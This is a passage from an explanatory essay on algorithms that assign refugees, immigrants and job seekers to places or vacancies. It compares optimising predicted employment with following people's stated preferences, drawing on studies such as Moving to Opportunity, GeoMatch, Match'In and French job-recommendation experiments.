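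The interviewers asked whether people were very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. The offer of a voucher raised reported happiness by 0.098 standard deviations (p = 0.013) but had no detectable effect on an index of economic self-sufficiency. Mental and physical health also seemed to improve slightly, though chance could explain those differences. About half of the families offered a voucher used it to move. If the offer did nothing for the rest, the effect on happiness among those who moved was nearly twice as large.

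The results match what the families had wanted. When they signed up, nearly 80% listed getting away from gangs and drugs among their two main reasons for moving, and only about 6% listed getting a job. In the follow-up, adults offered vouchers were less likely to feel unsafe in their neighbourhood during the day. A system designed to maximise adults' earnings would have had no basis for recommending these moves.

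The experiment does not estimate ρ for refugees or skilled immigrants. The families volunteered to move and came from unusually dangerous places, and almost all the adults interviewed were women. Ludwig also cautions that the results may not apply to larger programmes.

Effects can also differ within a family. As mentioned earlier, children who moved when young went on to earn more, a benefit that did not appear in the incomes of the adults they moved with. But Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues (2013), in *Long-Term Neighborhood Effects on Low-Income Families*, found mixed results among young people, with girls doing better on some measures and boys doing worse.

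### Evidence that work and income matter

But the same experiment also suggests that ρ is often positive. Ludwig reports that a fall of 13 percentage points in neighbourhood poverty raised wellbeing by about as much as the gap in wellbeing between families whose annual incomes differ by $13,000. This comparison works only because people with higher incomes tend to report being happier, even after adjusting for other characteristics, though it does not prove that the money makes them happier.

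Refugees' decisions about where to live also show that work matters to them. Acharya and colleagues cite research on refugees who left the American city where an agency had placed them. Most moved to find jobs or communities from their own country, even though moving is hard for people who have just arrived.

Strasser Ceballos and Kern give a rough indication of how far employment and social activity go together as goals. They applied GeoMatch's method to German survey data on 5,889 asylum seekers. They fitted models to people who arrived from 2013 to 2015, then used them to assign those who arrived from 2016 to 2018 to one of the 16 states. One version maximised the chance of finding work within three years, and the other the chance of being socially active, judged by a person's contacts, memberships and activities.

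| Goal of the assignment | Found work | Socially active |
|---|---|---|
| Actual placements | 15% | 28% |
| Maximise employment | 31% | 32% |
| Maximise social activity | 19% | 44% |

Changing the goal sent about 88% of people to a different state. Maximising employment still produced a quarter of the possible gain in social activity, and maximising social activity produced just under 30% of the possible gain in employment. These ratios are values of ρ in the formula above, the gain from choosing by the proxy divided by the gain from choosing by the real goal, and both are close to the 0.3 used in the example.

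That agreement should be given little weight, because the gains are the models' own predictions and the models predicted poorly. The winner's curse also inflates the gain on the outcome being maximised more than the gain on the other outcome, so the true correlation could be higher. A busy social life is also only a proxy for wellbeing.

### Advice for immigrants based on predicted income

Ferwerda, Adams-Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging the Power of Place*, propose a tool for skilled immigrants to Canada, who choose where to live. It predicts what each person would earn from employment in each of 52 regions during the first full calendar year after arrival. Users rule out the regions where they would not live. The tool then ranks the rest by predicted income and can show, for example, the top three.

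Of 17,640 immigrants who arrived in 2015 and 2016, 31% settled in Toronto. On average, the models ranked Toronto about 20th of the 52 regions for the people who chose it. Across Canada, the average rank of the chosen region was 26.5, the same as picking at random would produce. Ferwerda and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of information, citing studies in which newcomers chose cities simply because they had heard of them. But people who wanted to live near relatives, or in a particular climate, would also choose regions that rank poorly for income, so the ranks alone are not enough to tell whether people lacked information or had other priorities.

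In a backtest, the researchers assumed that 10% of immigrants would follow the advice and that each would consider only ten regions. Followers were predicted to earn $10,600 more, compared with an average income of $49,900. If 15% followed the advice and each considered 25 regions, the average predicted gain across all immigrants was $3,400, or about $23,000 per follower. Considering more regions roughly doubles the predicted gain per follower, although a longer list can also worsen the winner's curse.

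This design uses preferences only to rule out regions, so it doesn't distinguish between an acceptable region the person would love and one they would merely tolerate. The backtest had no data on what people wanted, so the researchers inferred it from where similar immigrants had settled. They say users should be told which measure the tool maximises, because the recommended region might not be best for other life goals or even for long-term earnings.

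Ferwerda and colleagues did not model what happens when many similar people get the same advice. They argue that newcomers might saturate a local job market or help a cluster of skilled workers grow. As safeguards, they propose quotas and regular retraining, which would stop the tool from recommending a region once incomes there fell. Retraining would be slow to help, because first-year incomes become known only a year or two after the people who caused the crowding arrive. It would also miss higher rents. The gains remained when the researchers adjusted incomes for the cost of living, but they used costs from before anyone had followed the advice.

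### Preferences first, with a minimum outcome

Acharya and colleagues give preferences a larger role. In their constrained priority mechanism, families go where they want as long as the average predicted outcome stays above a minimum set by the agency:

1. The agency sets the minimum, such as an average employment chance of 45%, and checks that at least one possible assignment reaches it.
2. Families rank the places they care about, and the agency puts the families in random order.
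3. The first family's top choice is tested. The algorithm works out the highest average that is still possible if the family goes there and everyone else goes wherever employment would be highest.
4. If that average meets the minimum, the family gets the place. Otherwise the algorithm tests the next place on the family's list.
5. A family is put on hold if none of its ranked places passes. The algorithm then moves on to the next family, considering only places with free slots.
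6. At the end, the algorithm assigns the families on hold so as to maximise predicted employment.

In an example from the paper, with names added here, three towns have one slot each, and the average chance of finding work must be at least 45%.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | Port, 10% | Mill, 50% | Lake, 90% |
| Goran | Port, 10% | Lake, 50% | Mill, 90% |

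Farah goes first and gets Port, because the average would still be 50% if Goran went to Mill. Port is then full, and sending Goran to Lake would lower the average to 30%, so Goran goes to Mill, Goran's last choice. Giving both people their second choices would also give an average of 50%, but the mechanism never produces that assignment, whoever goes first.

The mechanism guarantees that no family can get a better place by lying about its preferences, and that no other assignment that meets the minimum would make one family happier without making another less happy. The first guarantee requires that families are indifferent between the places they leave unranked. It may fail if they leave places out because they know nothing about them.

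The researchers tested the mechanism on 561 refugee families who arrived in the United States in the third quarter of 2016, and on 1,000 kindergarten pupils in Tennessee.

| Assignment | Predicted result | Got one of top three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Refugees, preferences first | 41% in work | 25% |
| Refugees, employment first | 52% in work | 15% |
| Pupils, preferences first | Test score of 1,502 | 42% |
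| Pupils, test scores first | Test score of 1,519 | 10% |

Under their actual placements, 34% of the refugees had work and the pupils' average score was 1,490. Following refugees' preferences raised predicted employment by only two points, to 36%, when each family's list included every place. The predicted gain was seven points when the lists included only ten places, because the algorithm then placed everyone who could not get one of them according to employment.

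For the average refugee family, the correlation between preferences and predicted employment was 0.03. If the preferences measured wellbeing correctly, choosing the place with the highest predicted employment out of 26 would raise a family's wellbeing by only about 0.06 standard deviations. However, no data existed on what these families wanted, so the researchers inferred their preferences from a model of who moved away within 90 days. A family that hated a city but could not afford to leave would seem content. The low correlation is also surprising given the finding that refugees often move to look for work.

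Families had similar preferences, with an average correlation of 0.67, so only a quarter of them could get one of their top three choices. Acharya and colleagues suggest showing families their predicted outcomes before they rank places, so that preferences and employment conflict less. That could make preferences even more alike if the same few cities look best for most families. In the researchers' simulations, fewer people got a top choice when preferences were more alike.

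### Matching on stated needs

The German tools Match'In and Re:Match do not use predicted outcomes at all. FAU's *Algorithm helps to improve allocation of asylum seekers to municipalities* (2024), from one of the universities that developed Match'In, explains that advisers in reception centres interview asylum seekers, while municipalities fill in a profile of what they offer. The algorithm builds an "ideal municipality" from each person's answers and ranks the real ones by how closely they match it. The answers cover seven areas, including work, health, housing and social ties, and each person can give one area double weight. Officials make the final decision. The project tested the procedure in more than 20 municipalities with adults travelling alone, and a second phase runs until 2027.

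Re:Match, which worked with Ukrainians, moved 78 people from Poland to six German municipalities between April and September 2023, according to Berlin Governance Platform's *ReMatch Report Interim Evaluation* (2024). The Global Compact on Refugees' *Re:Match* page gives a pilot total of 137. The algorithm first rules out municipalities that cannot meet a person's needs, then scores the rest. *Transition to Stability* (2025) describes its aim as maximising collective welfare across each group of arrivals, given the services and capacity available. The project also surveyed participants about their satisfaction after 30 days, six months and twelve months, which the employment-based tools do not routinely do. Such surveys cannot show how participants would have fared elsewhere.

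Re:Match and Match'In don't learn from past outcomes, so they avoid the winner's curse and the problems of retraining on their own placements. They can still cause crowding. If a municipality has a good language course, many people who want to learn German will be matched to it, and the course may fill long before the housing does. Re:Match updates its information on municipalities before placing each group, but Match'In did not update its information during its one-year pilot.

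### Jobs people like and jobs they can get

The French field experiments by Bied and colleagues are the most direct test of combining preferences with predicted outcomes. In their model, the value of showing someone a vacancy is the product of three things: the chance that the person applies, the chance that an application succeeds, and the average benefit of the job to those who would apply. Under a standard assumption about how tastes vary, this is proportional to

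−*p* × log(1 − *a*),

where *a* is the chance of applying and *p* is the chance of being hired after applying. The table gives three invented vacancies, with the index multiplied by 100.

| Vacancy | Chance of applying | Chance of success | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked but hard to get | 30% | 1% | 0.36 |
| Easy to get but disliked | 2% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Fairly good on both | 15% | 8% | 1.30 |

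A system that maximised applications would recommend the first vacancy, and one that maximised their success would recommend the second, even though the third vacancy is worth more than three times as much as either.

The French employment service already ranked vacancies by job seekers' stated criteria, with occupation and skills making up two-thirds of the score and pay less than 7%. Bied and colleagues compared a version of this ranking with a machine-learning ranking trained on past hires. On average, the top vacancy in the hiring-based ranking came 2,027th in the preference-based one.

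In March 2022, 18,947 job seekers each saw ten vacancies chosen by one of these rankings or by a mixture of them. People clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies chosen by stated criteria. The click rate was 0.64 percentage points higher for a mixture that kept the half of vacancies with the best hiring prospects and then sorted them by stated criteria. This mixture also received the highest ratings.

The second experiment, with 30,973 job seekers in June 2023, added new rankings, including one based on predicted applications and another based on hires predicted from both stated criteria and predicted applications. Each new ranking led to about twice as many applications as the ranking by stated criteria, though job seekers still applied to fewer than 1% of the vacancies shown. One mixture seemed to triple hires, but hires were so rare that this result is only borderline statistically significant.

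The researchers estimated that the new hiring-based ranking came close to the best that their model allows, but they calculated each vacancy's chance of success partly from that ranking's own scores, which gave it an advantage. The index also measures the value that people's applications imply, not how satisfied they were in the job.

The experiments nevertheless show that a proxy can work well when *a* is small. In that case −log(1 − *a*) is almost equal to *a*, so the index is almost the same as the chance that showing the vacancy leads to a hire, and predicting hires is nearly as good as predicting value. The index and the chance of a hire would diverge if recommendations persuaded many more people to apply, but crowding would also matter most then. Because the model leaves out competition, it would overstate the value of a vacancy recommended to hundreds of people.

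### Whether preferences are a better measure

Defenders of employment targets can object that preferences are also flawed proxies for wellbeing. People may not know the places they are ranking, as the popularity of Toronto suggests. Strasser Ceballos and Kern add that people in Match'In know which municipalities are taking part and may tailor their answers to be placed in a particular one. Others may misunderstand the questions, distrust the interviewer or say what they think is expected.

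The French results support the objection. Vacancies chosen by people's stated criteria received lower ratings and fewer clicks than those chosen by the hiring-based ranking. This may be partly because the employment service, not the job seekers, set the weights. Stated criteria also leave out the chance of being hired, which people consider when deciding whether to apply.

The Moving to Opportunity experiment suggests, by contrast, that people can sometimes tell what would improve their lives. Families said they wanted safety, and those offered housing vouchers became somewhat safer and happier. People may be better at judging what is wrong with a place they know than at predicting what an unfamiliar city would be like. If so, a tool should give more weight to a refugee's request to live near a hospital or a sister than to a refugee's ranking of 26 unfamiliar cantons.

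An agency can combine proxies. Suppose predicted employment has a correlation of 0.3 with wellbeing, stated preferences have a correlation of 0.4 with it, and the two are uncorrelated with each other. Their best weighted average then has a correlation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 with wellbeing. With 26 places, the gain in wellbeing is about 1.0 standard deviation, compared with 0.6 for employment alone and 0.8 for preferences alone. Equal weights do almost as well, so the agency would not need to know the correlations exactly.

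The agency would need to know whether each correlation is positive. If crowding had pushed the correlation for employment down to −0.3, equal weights would reduce the gain to 0.14, and the agency would do much better to use preferences alone. It could not detect such a change from employment records, so it would have to ask people how they are doing. In Moving to Opportunity, a single question with three possible answers was enough to detect a difference.
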